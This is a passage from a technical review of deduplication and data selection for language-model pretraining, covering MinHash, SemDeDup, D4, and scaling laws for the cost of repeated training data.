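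Deduplication had a much bigger effect on memorisation. Lee and colleagues had each large model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt, and counted a token as memorised if it was in a 50-token passage copied exactly from the training data. After one epoch, 1.93% of the tokens from the model trained on the original data were memorised, compared with 0.19% with near-duplicates removed and 0.14% with repeated passages removed.

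With prompts from duplicated training documents, the figures were 35.9%, 3.3% and 5.7%. With prompts from documents that had no duplicates, the first two models both scored 0.42%. Removing near-duplicates therefore does not protect text that appears only once in the corpus, such as a password or medical record. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generate a sequence about 1,000 times as often if it occurs ten times in the training data rather than once.

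Overlap between training and validation data also made existing models look better than they were. Transformer-XL, trained on LM1B, had a perplexity of 21.77 on the official validation set, but 10.11 on the sentences with near-duplicates in the training data and 23.58 on the rest.

Lee and colleagues conclude that deduplication has "no observed disadvantages", but they did not study its effect on downstream accuracy or look for harmful effects, and later experiments found one.

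### Within each snapshot or across all of them

Penedo and colleagues expected that removing more duplicates would give a better model. Their 96 Common Crawl snapshots contained about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. They first ran MinHash across the whole collection, working back from the newest snapshot. This removed up to 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. They then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion.

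The comparison between global deduplication and deduplication within snapshots used 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on random samples of 350 billion tokens. Models trained on the globally deduplicated data were hardly better than those trained on data with no deduplication, and scored far below models trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier web corpus. Models trained on data deduplicated within snapshots matched those trained on RefinedWeb.

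They then looked at a single snapshot from 2013, from which global deduplication had kept 31 billion tokens and removed about 460 billion. They deduplicated the removed text on its own, which left 171 billion tokens, and trained one model on this text and another on the kept text. The model trained on the removed text did better. On inspection, they found that the kept text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

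Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing huge clusters, with hundreds of thousands of copies. Removing clusters of fewer than about 100 documents, roughly the number of snapshots, may do harm. A plausible reason is that good pages tend to stay online. If a useful page appears in 50 snapshots and a spam page in one, deduplicating within snapshots keeps 50 copies of the useful page and one of the spam page, while global deduplication keeps one of each. The number of copies across snapshots would then be a rough measure of quality, and global deduplication removes that information.

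Four lighter forms of global deduplication, each further applied to the 20 trillion tokens, produced worse models than leaving the data alone. Keeping one page per web address removed 71.5% of the tokens, and three ways of removing repeated lines removed between 77.8% and 85%.

This is good evidence against global deduplication for a run of that length with only basic filters. It is weaker evidence for longer runs, because a random sample contains few of the repeats in the full corpus. Penedo and colleagues give the extreme example of 100 snapshots, each of 200 billion tokens, that are exact copies of each other. A sample of 350 billion tokens would contain each page 1.75 times on average, whereas a run over all 20 trillion would include every page 100 times. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much those repeats would harm a model trained on the full corpus.

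Some teams still deduplicate globally in 2026. Li and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this removes many good samples, but say that their much larger volume of data makes up for it. They exempt small datasets that they know to be good. The extra data helps with any shortage of text but doesn't change the proportion of good pages among those left, so their approach also depends on later quality filters. Another reason they deduplicate globally is that their corpus combines many public datasets derived from Common Crawl, and the same page may appear in several of them.

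Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Tucano 2 Cool*, treat these two kinds of overlap differently. To build a 320-billion-token Portuguese corpus, they deduplicated existing public datasets globally because they expected heavy overlap among them. They deduplicated new Common Crawl data within each snapshot, as FineWeb did, using the same 14 bands of 8 hashes. This seems a sensible compromise, since an accidental copy in a second dataset is weaker evidence of a page's quality than its survival on the web for years.

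### Lowering the weight of common text

He, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *SoftDedup*, keep every document but sample the more repetitive ones less often. They train a 4-gram model on the corpus itself and use it to calculate each document's "commonness", the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

p(x) = (P₁ × P₂ × … × P_N)^(1/N)

A document with many copies gets a high commonness value because the model has counted its phrases many times. The method sorts the documents into 20 groups by commonness and gives each group a sampling weight proportional to (1/p)^T, where p is the commonness at that group's quantile. It sets T so that the rarest group gets about ten times the weight of the most common one.

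The SoftDedup paper tested its method on the Common Crawl part of RedPajama, which had already been processed with CCNet, by training models of 1.3 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens. Average accuracy over 12 tasks was 36.78% with no further deduplication, 37.38% with SlimPajama, a version deduplicated with MinHash, and 38.55% with SoftDedup. SlimPajama's builders also removed short documents, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of MinHash.

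Probably not all of SoftDedup's gain comes from handling duplicates. It measures commonness as the reciprocal of perplexity, so it favours text with high perplexity under a model of the same corpus, and Ankner and colleagues found that selecting such text can improve accuracy by itself. SoftDedup also raised average accuracy by about one point on SlimPajama and RefinedWeb, which had already been thoroughly deduplicated, and reached the baseline's perplexity there in 26% to 39% fewer training steps. These results are consistent with a method that partly selects for difficult text, which may be just as useful as handling duplicates. Scoring also takes little compute compared with training, since 40 billion tokens took seven hours to score on four processor cores, while training took at least 930 GPU hours.

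### Cost and growing corpora

MinHash is slow at the scale of trillions of tokens, mostly because every shingle must go through every hash function. *SEDD* (Son, Kim and Lee, 2026) moves the work to GPUs and replaces the usual hash with a rolling one. Neighbouring shingles overlap almost entirely, so a rolling hash computes each value from the previous one by dropping the first character and adding the next. SEDD also streams data between machines instead of rewriting the whole dataset to disk in a new order.

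On 30 million documents and four GPUs, SEDD was up to 158 times as fast as SlimPajama's CPU tool and up to 7.8 times as fast as NVIDIA's GPU tool, NeMo Curator. It processed 1.2 trillion tokens in three hours on 32 V100 GPUs, which date from 2017. The sets of duplicates it found had a Jaccard index of over 0.95 with those from standard MinHash.

When a corpus keeps growing, each new snapshot or dataset has to be compared with everything already there, so speed alone isn't enough. Yang and colleagues built PUFFER for this at the AI company Zyphra. For each band, it keeps a sorted list of 64-bit keys on disk and looks up new documents by binary search. With 16 bands, this takes 128 bytes per document, against about 6.5 KB for an ordinary MinHash table in memory. In testing, the ordinary table exceeded the 900 GiB limit after 174 million documents.

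PUFFER indexed a billion documents, arriving in forty batches, in about 1.75 hours. The test used synthetic keys, and the time excludes computing the hashes. PUFFER was 11 times as fast as LSHBloom in the same test. LSHBloom stores the bands in Bloom filters and produces more errors once it exceeds its planned capacity. Zyphra has used PUFFER on more than 30 billion documents. The lists also record which dataset each key came from, so the company can remove a dataset after a licensing complaint without rebuilding the whole index.

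## Removing semantic duplicates with SemDeDup and D4

MinHash misses many pairs of pages built from the same template, and almost all pairs that make the same points in different words. SemDeDup (semantic deduplication) looks for such pairs by comparing embeddings instead of wording. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) tested it on images and text, and it worked much better on images.

SemDeDup distinguishes semantic duplicates from semantically redundant data. Two crops of the same photo are semantic duplicates, as are two sentences that differ only in a few synonyms. Photos of two golden retrievers in two parks are redundant but not duplicates. A strict similarity threshold removes mostly duplicates, while a looser one also removes redundant items.

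### The algorithm

SemDeDup has four steps:

1. Compute an embedding for every document with an existing model.
2. Group the embeddings into k clusters with k-means. This algorithm starts with k centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. The final centres are the centroids.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair within a cluster, and treat a pair as duplicates if cos(a, b) ≥ 1 − ε.
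4. Keep one document from each group of duplicates, by default the one least similar to the centroid.

The threshold ε sets how different two documents can be and still count as duplicates. With ε = 0.05, documents count as duplicates if their similarity is at least 0.95. A larger ε removes more documents.

The published pseudocode doesn't actually form groups in step 4. It sorts each cluster from the least to the most similar to the centroid, then removes every document that duplicates one earlier in the list. Here is an invented cluster of four pages, in that order:

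| Page | Highest similarity to an earlier page | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide to fixing a dripping tap | none | keep | keep |
| Dayton plumber | 0.60 (tap guide) | keep | keep |
| Toledo plumber, same template | 0.99 (Dayton) | remove | remove |
| Akron plumber, different wording | 0.97 (Toledo) | keep | remove |

At the looser threshold, the algorithm removes the Akron page because it resembles the Toledo page, which was already removed. If the Akron page's similarity to the surviving Dayton page is 0.92, the two would not count as duplicates. SemDeDup can therefore produce the same kind of chain as MinHash clustering, and chains get longer as ε rises.

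### What clustering saves and misses

Comparing every pair among n items takes about n² comparisons, which is 1.9 × 10¹⁷ for 440 million items. With k clusters of equal size, each cluster needs (n/k)² comparisons, so the total is

k × (n/k)² = n²/k

With 50,000 clusters, this comes to 3.9 × 10¹² (the paper prints 4.6 × 10¹²). Real clusters vary in size, which raises the total. The average cluster in the image experiments had about 8,750 members, but a few had more than 300,000, and a cluster of 300,000 needs nearly 1,200 times as many comparisons as an average one.

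SemDeDup never compares documents in different clusters, so it misses duplicates on opposite sides of a boundary. To estimate how many, Abbas and colleagues searched 2,000 clusters along with the 20 nearest to each. SemDeDup had found 94.6% of the duplicates at a threshold that kept 63% of the data, and 89.0% at one that kept 40%. These figures may be slightly too high, since some duplicates could lie further away. Using 10,000 clusters raised the figures only to 95.3% and 90.8%, and required about five times as many comparisons.

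### Results on images

The image experiments used LAION-440M, a set of 440 million captioned images from the web. Abbas and colleagues used different fractions of this set to train CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. They measured its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark, without training it on ImageNet's labelled examples.

| Share of LAION-440M kept | SemDeDup | Random removal |
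|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68.74% | 68.74% |
| 80% | 68.80% | 68.29% |
| 63% (random: 60%) | 68.66% | 66.12% |
| 50% | 68.27% | not tested |
| 40% | 66.90% | 64.82% |
| 20% | 60.24% | 58.86% |

SemDeDup removed 37% of the data with practically no loss of accuracy, and 50% with a loss of 0.47 points. Average accuracy over 24 image tasks rose from 54.1% to 55.7% when 37% was removed. For 50% removed, the paper gives two different averages, 52.4% and 54.6%, which fall on either side of the 54.1% baseline.

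LAION contained many duplicates because its builders had deduplicated it only by web address. One cluster held about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another held about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon. Half of the images had a duplicate at ε = 0.03. Keeping only 55% of a less heavily filtered subset of 233 million images lowered ImageNet accuracy from 64.6% to 63.6%.

Every model made 32 passes over its training set regardless of the set's size, so halving the data halved the training compute. When Abbas and colleagues trained longer on the halved set, for 75% of the original number of steps, accuracy reached 69.21%, slightly above the baseline.

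### Results on text

For text, Abbas and colleagues used C4, which was already partly deduplicated. They computed embeddings with a 125-million-parameter model from OPT, Meta's open family of language models, and grouped them into 11,000 clusters. They then trained new 125-million-parameter models for one pass over the remaining data. The table shows perplexity averaged over three runs, on OPT's validation text and on a set of instructions with answers.

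| Share of C4 kept | Method | OPT validation text | Instructions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 47.13 | 29.60 |
| 96% | MinHash | 47.33 | 29.79 |
| 96% | SemDeDup | 47.18 | 29.69 |
| 96% | random | 47.75 | 29.95 |
| 80% | SemDeDup | 49.04 | 30.98 |
| 80% | random | 50.66 | 31.65 |
| 20% | SemDeDup | 70.17 | 43.16 |
| 20% | random | 95.05 | 60.63 |

SemDeDup beat random removal at every dataset size, but when it kept 96% of C4, its lead over MinHash was within the variation between runs. Abbas and colleagues write that SemDeDup matches the MinHash baseline while keeping only 80% of C4, compared with 96.1% for MinHash. But in their appendix, SemDeDup's perplexity at 80% was worse than MinHash's, at 49.04 versus 47.33.

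The SemDeDup paper also reports results for 1.3-billion-parameter models, with one training run for each setting. With 96% of the data, SemDeDup gave a perplexity of 54.88 on the OPT text, compared with 55.69 for the full set. But random removal gave 55.20, also better than the full set, so the differences may be noise. These models had higher perplexity than the smaller ones, possibly because the team had lowered their learning rate to keep training stable. The results are weak evidence about larger models.

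A model that makes only one pass over a smaller training set also trains for fewer steps. To separate the effect of pruning from that of shorter training, Abbas and colleagues repeated the pruned sets until the model reached the baseline's perplexity. This took up to 10–15% less compute than one pass over the full data. Heavy pruning reduced compute the most, while keeping 80% of the data reduced it by about 5% on the instruction set.

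SemDeDup's 50% figure comes from a dataset of captioned images that contained very many copies, with 32 training passes over the data. Its text experiments show a much smaller saving, and only when training repeats data. The paper therefore doesn't show that half of any text corpus can be removed, though people sometimes cite it for that claim.

How much text is redundant depends on the corpus and on earlier cleaning. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which trained a language model for manufacturing, removed about 80% of its documents with MinHash followed by SemDeDup. The documents came from FineWeb, which keeps copies of a page from different snapshots, so ordinary repeats probably made up much of the removed text.

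### Sensitivity and cost

Abbas and colleagues varied three other settings, all on LAION with 40% of the data kept. None made much difference to ImageNet accuracy:

- Going from 10,000 to 50,000 to 70,000 clusters gave 66.56%, 66.90% and 67.11%.
- Embeddings from a CLIP model trained on LAION itself gave 66.90%, and those from OpenAI's CLIP model, trained on a private dataset, gave 66.96%.
- Keeping the copy farthest from the centroid or a random copy gave 66.90%, and keeping the nearest gave 66.73%.

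Text may not behave the same way, especially for the embedding model, because two models trained to match images to captions probably have more in common than a language model and a sentence encoder.

With 50,000 clusters, deduplication took 110 GPU hours. That was just under 1% of the 11,541 hours needed to train CLIP on the full set for 32 epochs, but close to 30% of the time for a single epoch. With 10,000 clusters, it took 164 hours, or about 1.4% of the full training run. Language models are usually trained for only a few epochs, so the relative overhead depends mainly on how small the embedding model is compared with the model to be trained.

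### From duplicates to diversity with D4

D4 (Tirumala, Simig and colleagues, 2023), short for Document De-Duplication and Diversification, combines SemDeDup with SSL Prototypes, a method from work on images by Sorscher and colleagues. SSL Prototypes clusters the data and discards the items closest to their centroids, on the theory that a model needs few typical examples and learns more from unusual ones.

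Templated pages make this method less effective. Tirumala and colleagues found clusters consisting almost entirely of hotel-deal pages, notices about suspended Californian companies, or census entries for Indian villages, all of which remained after MinHash deduplication. In a cluster of village pages, a page's distance to the centroid mostly reflects the village's name and numbers, so it doesn't reliably show whether the page is unusual. K-means also uses a fixed number of clusters, so if templates take up thousands of them, unrelated topics are grouped together in the rest.

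D4 therefore removes the templates before looking for typical documents:

1. Run SemDeDup and keep a share R_dedup of the documents.
2. Cluster the remaining documents again.
3. Apply SSL Prototypes and keep a share R_proto of them.

The overall share kept is R = R_dedup × R_proto. Tirumala and colleagues set R_dedup to 0.75, so R = 0.25 means that step 3 keeps a third of the documents left after deduplication. From 400 million documents, SemDeDup would leave 300 million, and SSL Prototypes would then keep 100 million of those. When the researchers skipped step 2 and reused the original clusters, perplexity was clearly worse.

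The source data came from five Common Crawl snapshots, cleaned with CCNet and MinHash. The main experiments used a fixed token budget, so keeping a quarter of the documents required starting with four times as much text. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of D4 data reached the baseline's final perplexity with about 20% fewer updates. At the end of training, its average accuracy over 16 tasks was about 2 points higher than the baseline's.

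The 20% saving came to 4,300 GPU hours. Computing embeddings for 400 billion tokens took 888 hours, so the net saving was 3,412 hours, or about 16%. Tirumala and colleagues trained the 6.7-billion-parameter models only once each, but D4 also did better in three runs at each smaller size. They suspect that stricter MinHash settings would have removed more of the templates and made the SemDeDup step less necessary.

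They also tested D4 with a fixed pool of 40 billion tokens. All the models had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 40 billion tokens:

| Training data | Epochs | Perplexity, non-web text | Perplexity, instructions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 1 | 16.27 | 14.19 |
| Random half | 2 | 16.39 | 14.37 |
| Half selected with D4 | 2 | 16.10 | 13.85 |

Two passes over the D4 selection beat one pass over all the data, by about 1% on non-web text and 2.4% on the instruction set. With the selection method held constant, however, new text was usually better than repeated text, so this result doesn't show that repetition itself helped. D4's advantage over new random text disappeared by about five epochs.

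The gains also depend on the validation text. D4 lowered perplexity on most sources outside the web crawl, such as Wikipedia and patents, but raised it on C4 and other Common Crawl text. Tirumala and colleagues traced the increase to web documents with very similar neighbours in the training set. The baseline model had low perplexity on these documents, but perplexity rose when D4 removed many of their neighbours.

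Among the 1.3-billion-parameter models, lower perplexity on web text correlated with slightly lower downstream accuracy, while lower perplexity on the instruction dataset correlated with higher accuracy. This is a good reason not to judge D4 by web perplexity alone. D4's worse perplexity on web text is still a real loss, since a model meant to handle ordinary web pages may well be worse at that job.

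A later paper gives some support for selecting diverse text, although it did not test SemDeDup or D4. In *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from a small random selection and repeatedly add documents whose embeddings point in directions that the selection barely covers. They trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens of deduplicated Common Crawl text. Average accuracy over seven tasks was 47.66% with random selection, 48.17% when their method kept half the documents and 48.91% when it kept 40%. Another method, which aims for even coverage of the embedding space, scored slightly below random selection when it kept half the documents and slightly above it at 40%.

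### The choice of embedding model

An embedding model can group documents by features that have little to do with their content. SemDeDup and D4 use OPT's embedding of a document's last token, and Tirumala and colleagues found that this embedding gives too much weight to the document's ending. Thousands of unrelated articles could be grouped together if they all ended with the same email address.

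Sentence encoders, which learn from pairs of similar sentences, have the opposite problem. Those that Tirumala and colleagues tried read only the first few hundred tokens of each document, and D4 then removed too many long documents. Splitting documents into chunks and averaging the embeddings, as in ManufactuBERT, covers the whole text, but D4 still removed too many long documents in a small-scale test.

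In the D4 experiments, models with up to 1.3 billion parameters did better when trained on data selected with sentence encoders than with OPT, but at 6.7 billion parameters, data selected with OPT gave better results. NVIDIA's *Semantic Deduplication*, a guide to its NeMo Curator software, advises against OPT-style models and recommends sentence encoders. That advice is sensible for finding documents with similar meanings, but the largest D4 experiment favored OPT for selecting pretraining data.

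Sophisticated embeddings may not be necessary. Sam, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining*, grouped text from the Pile with several embedding models and kept one example per group. Every selection produced better 1.7-billion-parameter models than random selection did. Averaging a small language model's input vectors for each token, which ignores word order, was competitive with methods that need much more compute.

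### Current practice

Some current pipelines have no semantic step. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes exact hashing, MinHash and an edit-distance check, with no embeddings.

*MobileLLM-R2* used exact hashing and then semantic deduplication, without a MinHash step in between. The semantic step used a sentence encoder and a similarity threshold of 0.92 (ε = 0.08). The paper reports removing 11.6% of tokens, but this includes exact copies, so the share of semantic duplicates is smaller, and MinHash would probably have caught many of those too.

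NVIDIA's software follows the four steps of SemDeDup. Its default ε is 0.01, but its quick-start example uses 0.07, which removes far more. Its default of 100 clusters suits small datasets. Tirumala and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that the number of clusters, k, should be about the square root of the number of items, which gives 10,000 clusters for 100 million documents. Using 100 clusters instead would require 100 times as many comparisons.

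In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a 2-trillion-token English corpus at the Chinese company Meituan. MinHash reduced their pool from 23.3 billion documents to 8.0 billion, and semantic deduplication removed another 19.4%. Much of the remaining redundancy came from templated pages, such as salary calculators for each US state, and from later crawls of pages that had changed just enough for MinHash to miss them.

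Instead of removing a document after one match, their soft rule adds up points from several:

| Similarity | Points per match | False positives, single match | False positives, soft rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99–1.00 | 8 | 37.5% | 28.0% |
| 0.98–0.99 | 7 | 34.8% | 21.9% |
| 0.96–0.98 | 6 | 42.2% | 23.1% |
| 0.95–0.96 | 5 | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| 0.94–0.95 | 4 | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| 0.92–0.94 | 3 | 71.6% | 34.5% |
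| 0.90–0.92 | 2 | 85.0% | 44.4% |

The rule removes a document once it has 10 points. One match at 0.995 gives 8 points, which is not enough, but a second match at 0.93 brings the total to 11. Five matches at 0.91 are also enough. The algorithm processes each cluster in batches, and within a batch, a single match above a strict threshold is enough to remove a document. A document whose only duplicate is in another batch always survives, however close the match.

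The soft rule clearly made fewer errors than single matches, but more than a quarter of its removals in the highest band were still false positives. The CuraWeb team argues that errors should become exponentially rarer as more matches are required, but this holds only if the errors are independent. If an embedding model overweights a shared opening, a page may match many others for the same wrong reason.

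The training evidence is also incomplete. A 3-billion-parameter model trained without the semantic step scored lower on benchmarks, which supports having such a step, but no training run compared the soft rule with a hard threshold.

The semantic step reduced technical text the most. The share of science, technology, engineering and mathematics documents fell from 25.1% to 19.5%, which, combined with the document counts, implies that the step removed about 37% of technical documents and 13% of the rest. Some of the removed technical pages may have been calculators and other templates, but the soft rule was meant to protect specialised documents that share a lot of terminology, so the difference is worth investigating.

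### Choosing and auditing a threshold

Abbas and colleagues choose ε to reach a target dataset size. They try two values on 10% of the clusters and interpolate, because the share of documents kept falls roughly linearly as ε rises. If ε = 0.10 keeps 80% and ε = 0.20 keeps 50%, ε = 0.15 should keep about 65%. This takes only minutes once the clusters exist, but it doesn't test whether the removed documents were duplicates.

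A threshold from another project may not transfer, because similarity scores are not comparable between embedding models. CuraWeb tested four models on pairs with similarities from 0.90 to 1.00, labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4o. One model, jina-v3, gave too much weight to the openings of documents, and over 40% of its high-similarity matches were false. A threshold of 0.92 can therefore wrongly remove far more documents with one model than with another.

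A better approach is to compute the similarities first and set the threshold after reading examples. NVIDIA's software lets users do this by running the clustering and comparison steps without ε. An auditor can then sample pairs from narrow bands of similarity, label them, and choose the lowest band with an acceptable error rate. With 200 pairs per band, an observed error rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Sampling whole removals is also useful, because chains can delete a document that has no close match among those kept.

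Whether two documents should be labeled duplicates depends on what someone wants from the data. Two of the village pages in the D4 paper share nearly all their wording, but one reports 677 workers and the other 22. Someone who wants varied prose would keep only one page, but dropping either would lose census facts. Model size may matter too, as *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) presents evidence that larger models treat paraphrases more like exact repeats.

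An encoder known for measuring meaning can still be worse at finding duplicates than one trained for the task. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) describes a test on news articles with labelled duplicates, including abridged and badly scanned copies. Methods were scored by the adjusted Rand index, which is 100 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one. The best method scored 93.7 using models trained to recognise such copies, and 69.3 using an off-the-shelf sentence encoder.

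After choosing a threshold, curators should compare document lengths and topic shares before and after removal, which would reveal D4's bias against long documents and CuraWeb's loss of technical ones. The most direct test is an ablation with three training sets: the full data, the deduplicated data and a random subset the same size as the deduplicated data. The random subset shows how much of any change comes from having less text.

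## What repeated data costs a model

Training runs contain repeated text even after deduplication. MinHash misses some near-duplicates, and developers also repeat text on purpose by training for several epochs or giving a small source a high weight. The harm depends on how the repeats are spread. Training on a whole corpus four times does little harm, but repeating a small part of it a hundred times can waste a third of the compute.

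### Repeating the whole corpus

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on subsets of C4. The models had between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, and the longest runs made 1,500 passes over their data. The team started from the Chinchilla law, a standard formula for predicting loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to real runs. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The formula assumes that every token is new, so Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D with D′, the number of new tokens worth as much as the repeated ones.

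They assumed that each pass is worth a fixed fraction δ less than the one before. For U unique tokens and R further passes after the first,

D′ = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^R U

With δ = 0.25, five passes over a million tokens are worth 1 + 0.75 + 0.56 + 0.42 + 0.32 = 3.05 million new tokens. When δ is small, the sum is close to

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where R* = (1 − δ)/δ. The fitted value of R* was 15.4, which means that each pass is worth about 6% less than the last.

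| Epochs | Worth in new data | Value per token, relative to new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × U | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 × U | 93% |
| 16 | 10.6 × U | 66% |
| 40 | 15.2 × U | 38% |
| no limit | 16.4 × U | towards 0% |

People usually cite the finding that training on the same data for up to about four epochs does almost no harm. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion different tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues trained 4.2-billion-parameter models on 84 billion tokens each, with five runs per setting, and average scores on 19 tasks did not differ significantly until training went past about four epochs.

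They also tested whether heavy deduplication is worth the repetition it causes. They removed every document that shared a 100-character passage with another, then trained a model for four passes over the remaining 21 billion tokens. It scored no better on their tasks than a model trained without deduplication. They note that these tasks would not have shown other benefits, such as less memorisation.

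### When more passes raise the loss

Repeating data too many times can make a model worse, although under the decay law further passes eventually become useless but never harmful. Muennighoff and colleagues saw loss rise partway through training in runs of 44 epochs, and they removed such outliers before fitting their formula. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) also report rising loss when a small domain is repeated too often. This is overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training text and gets worse at predicting new text.

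Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count repeated tokens at full value but add a penalty for overfitting. The simplest version of their law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

where P is a fitted constant. Doubling the model size or halving the unique data doubles the penalty. They fitted this law and more complex versions to hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on FineWeb for up to 16 epochs. Even the simplest version fitted much better than the decay law, including on Muennighoff and colleagues' own published runs.

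The two laws give different advice on how to spend compute when data is scarce. Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training the model that each law recommended for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs:

| Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, treating repeats as new | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
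| Lovelace and colleagues, full version | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Muennighoff and colleagues advised putting extra compute into more epochs rather than more parameters. Lovelace and colleagues trace that advice to the constants in the underlying Chinchilla law, which came from a different team's models. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation among Muennighoff and colleagues' single-epoch runs. Refitting them raised this to 99% and removed most of the disagreement. But the older advice also held up in a test on 25 billion unique tokens with several hundred times as much compute, where the recommended model beat a larger one trained for fewer epochs. The question is therefore still open for large runs, though a few epochs look safe under either law.

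Stronger weight decay makes repetition less harmful. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to memorise details. Raising it from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting constant P by about 70%. It also raised the loss when no data was repeated, so it is only worthwhile when data is scarce. With 250 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the best configuration under strong weight decay reached a perplexity of 20.34, compared with 23.13 at the usual setting.

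### Repeating one domain on purpose

Model developers more often repeat a single valuable source than a whole corpus. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) mixed web text with data from one of four domains (code, mathematics, Wikipedia or medical text) and trained models on one to seven passes over the domain data. They fixed the total number of training tokens for each model size, so each extra pass replaced some web text.

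Held-out loss was lowest at around five passes for mathematics and at fewer passes for the other three domains. Across all the settings, the best number of passes correlated at −0.94 with the domain's lowest loss, so text that is easier to predict can, it seems, be repeated more times before loss rises. This pattern comes from only four domains and still needs to be checked on new data.

They also found that larger models tolerated slightly more repetition, whereas the usual finding is that larger models overfit sooner. The results differ because earlier comparisons gave large and small models the same data, while this one increased the data in proportion to the number of parameters. In Lovelace and colleagues' formula, N/U then stays constant, so the penalty doesn't grow with model size. The practical advice is to use a small proxy model with the same ratio of tokens to parameters as the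 final model to choose the number of passes.

These best values apply to loss on the repeated domain, and a model can improve there while getting worse elsewhere. To fill a token budget, curators can also loosen the filter, as Sedova and colleagues recommend when the best text is very scarce, or choose which documents to repeat, as D4 does.

### A small part repeated many times

Accidental duplication is usually very uneven. Most pages in a crawl may be unique while a few appear hundreds of times. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) imitated this by drawing 90% of the training tokens from text the model saw once and 10% from a small set it saw repeatedly. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens.

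With repeated data fixed at 10% of the tokens, repeating it an intermediate number of times did more harm than repeating it far fewer or far more times. When an 800-million-parameter model saw 0.1% of the data 100 times, its loss on new text was nearly as high as that of a 340-million-parameter model.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest an explanation based on what lowers the training loss. An 800-million-parameter model typically has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and one half the size about 2.2. Suppose the larger model uses half its capacity to memorise the repeated text perfectly. Its average training loss is then

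0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly better than 2.0, so training favours memorisation even though the model becomes worse on everything else. The damage is greatest when the repeated set is small enough to memorise but large enough that memorising it uses much of the model's capacity. A model can't memorise a large set in which each document appears only a few times, and memorising a tiny set takes little capacity. Accordingly, the damage peaked at about the point where training loss on the repeated text approached zero, which builders can watch for during a run.

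Repetition particularly damaged models' ability to copy from earlier in a text. Hernandez and colleagues tested this with the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, pasted 11 times in a row. When 3% of training tokens were repeated at the most harmful frequency, models copied as poorly as normally trained models a third of their size, although their general loss matched that of models only about 15% smaller. In the last three places where "Potters" appeared, a very small model trained normally gave the ending "ters" a probability above 97% after "Pot", while one trained with repeats gave it less than 4%.

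### The cost in compute

Hernandez and colleagues trained all their models on the same number of tokens, so the small models had far more data per parameter than the large ones. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* with token counts that grew with model size, and expressed the damage as wasted compute.

The study used models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, trained on a deduplicated set of educational web pages. The standard training length was 20 tokens per parameter, and most sizes also had shorter and longer runs. Repeated documents always supplied 10% of the tokens. The runs varied in whether these tokens came from many documents with a few copies each or a few documents with many copies.

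Loss was again worst at an intermediate number of copies, where it was between 1.0% and 4.2% above that of a run without repeats. The smallest model did worst at about 1,400 copies and the largest at about 155. The figures for the largest model work out as follows:

- Training tokens: 344 million × 20 = 6.9 billion
- Tokens from repeated documents: 10% of that, or 690 million
- Unique text among them: 690 million / 155 = about 4.5 million tokens
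- Compute: 6 × 344 million × 6.9 billion = 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs

To convert loss into compute, Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a curve to six runs without repeats, one for each model size:

L(C) = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317)

For 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the curve gives a loss of about 2.93 for a clean run. The model with the worst repetition ended at about 3.01, which a clean run should reach with 67% as much compute, so the compute-equivalent loss is 33%. If the repeated tokens had merely been useless, the waste would have been closer to 10%. At the smallest model size, the compute-equivalent loss was 19%.

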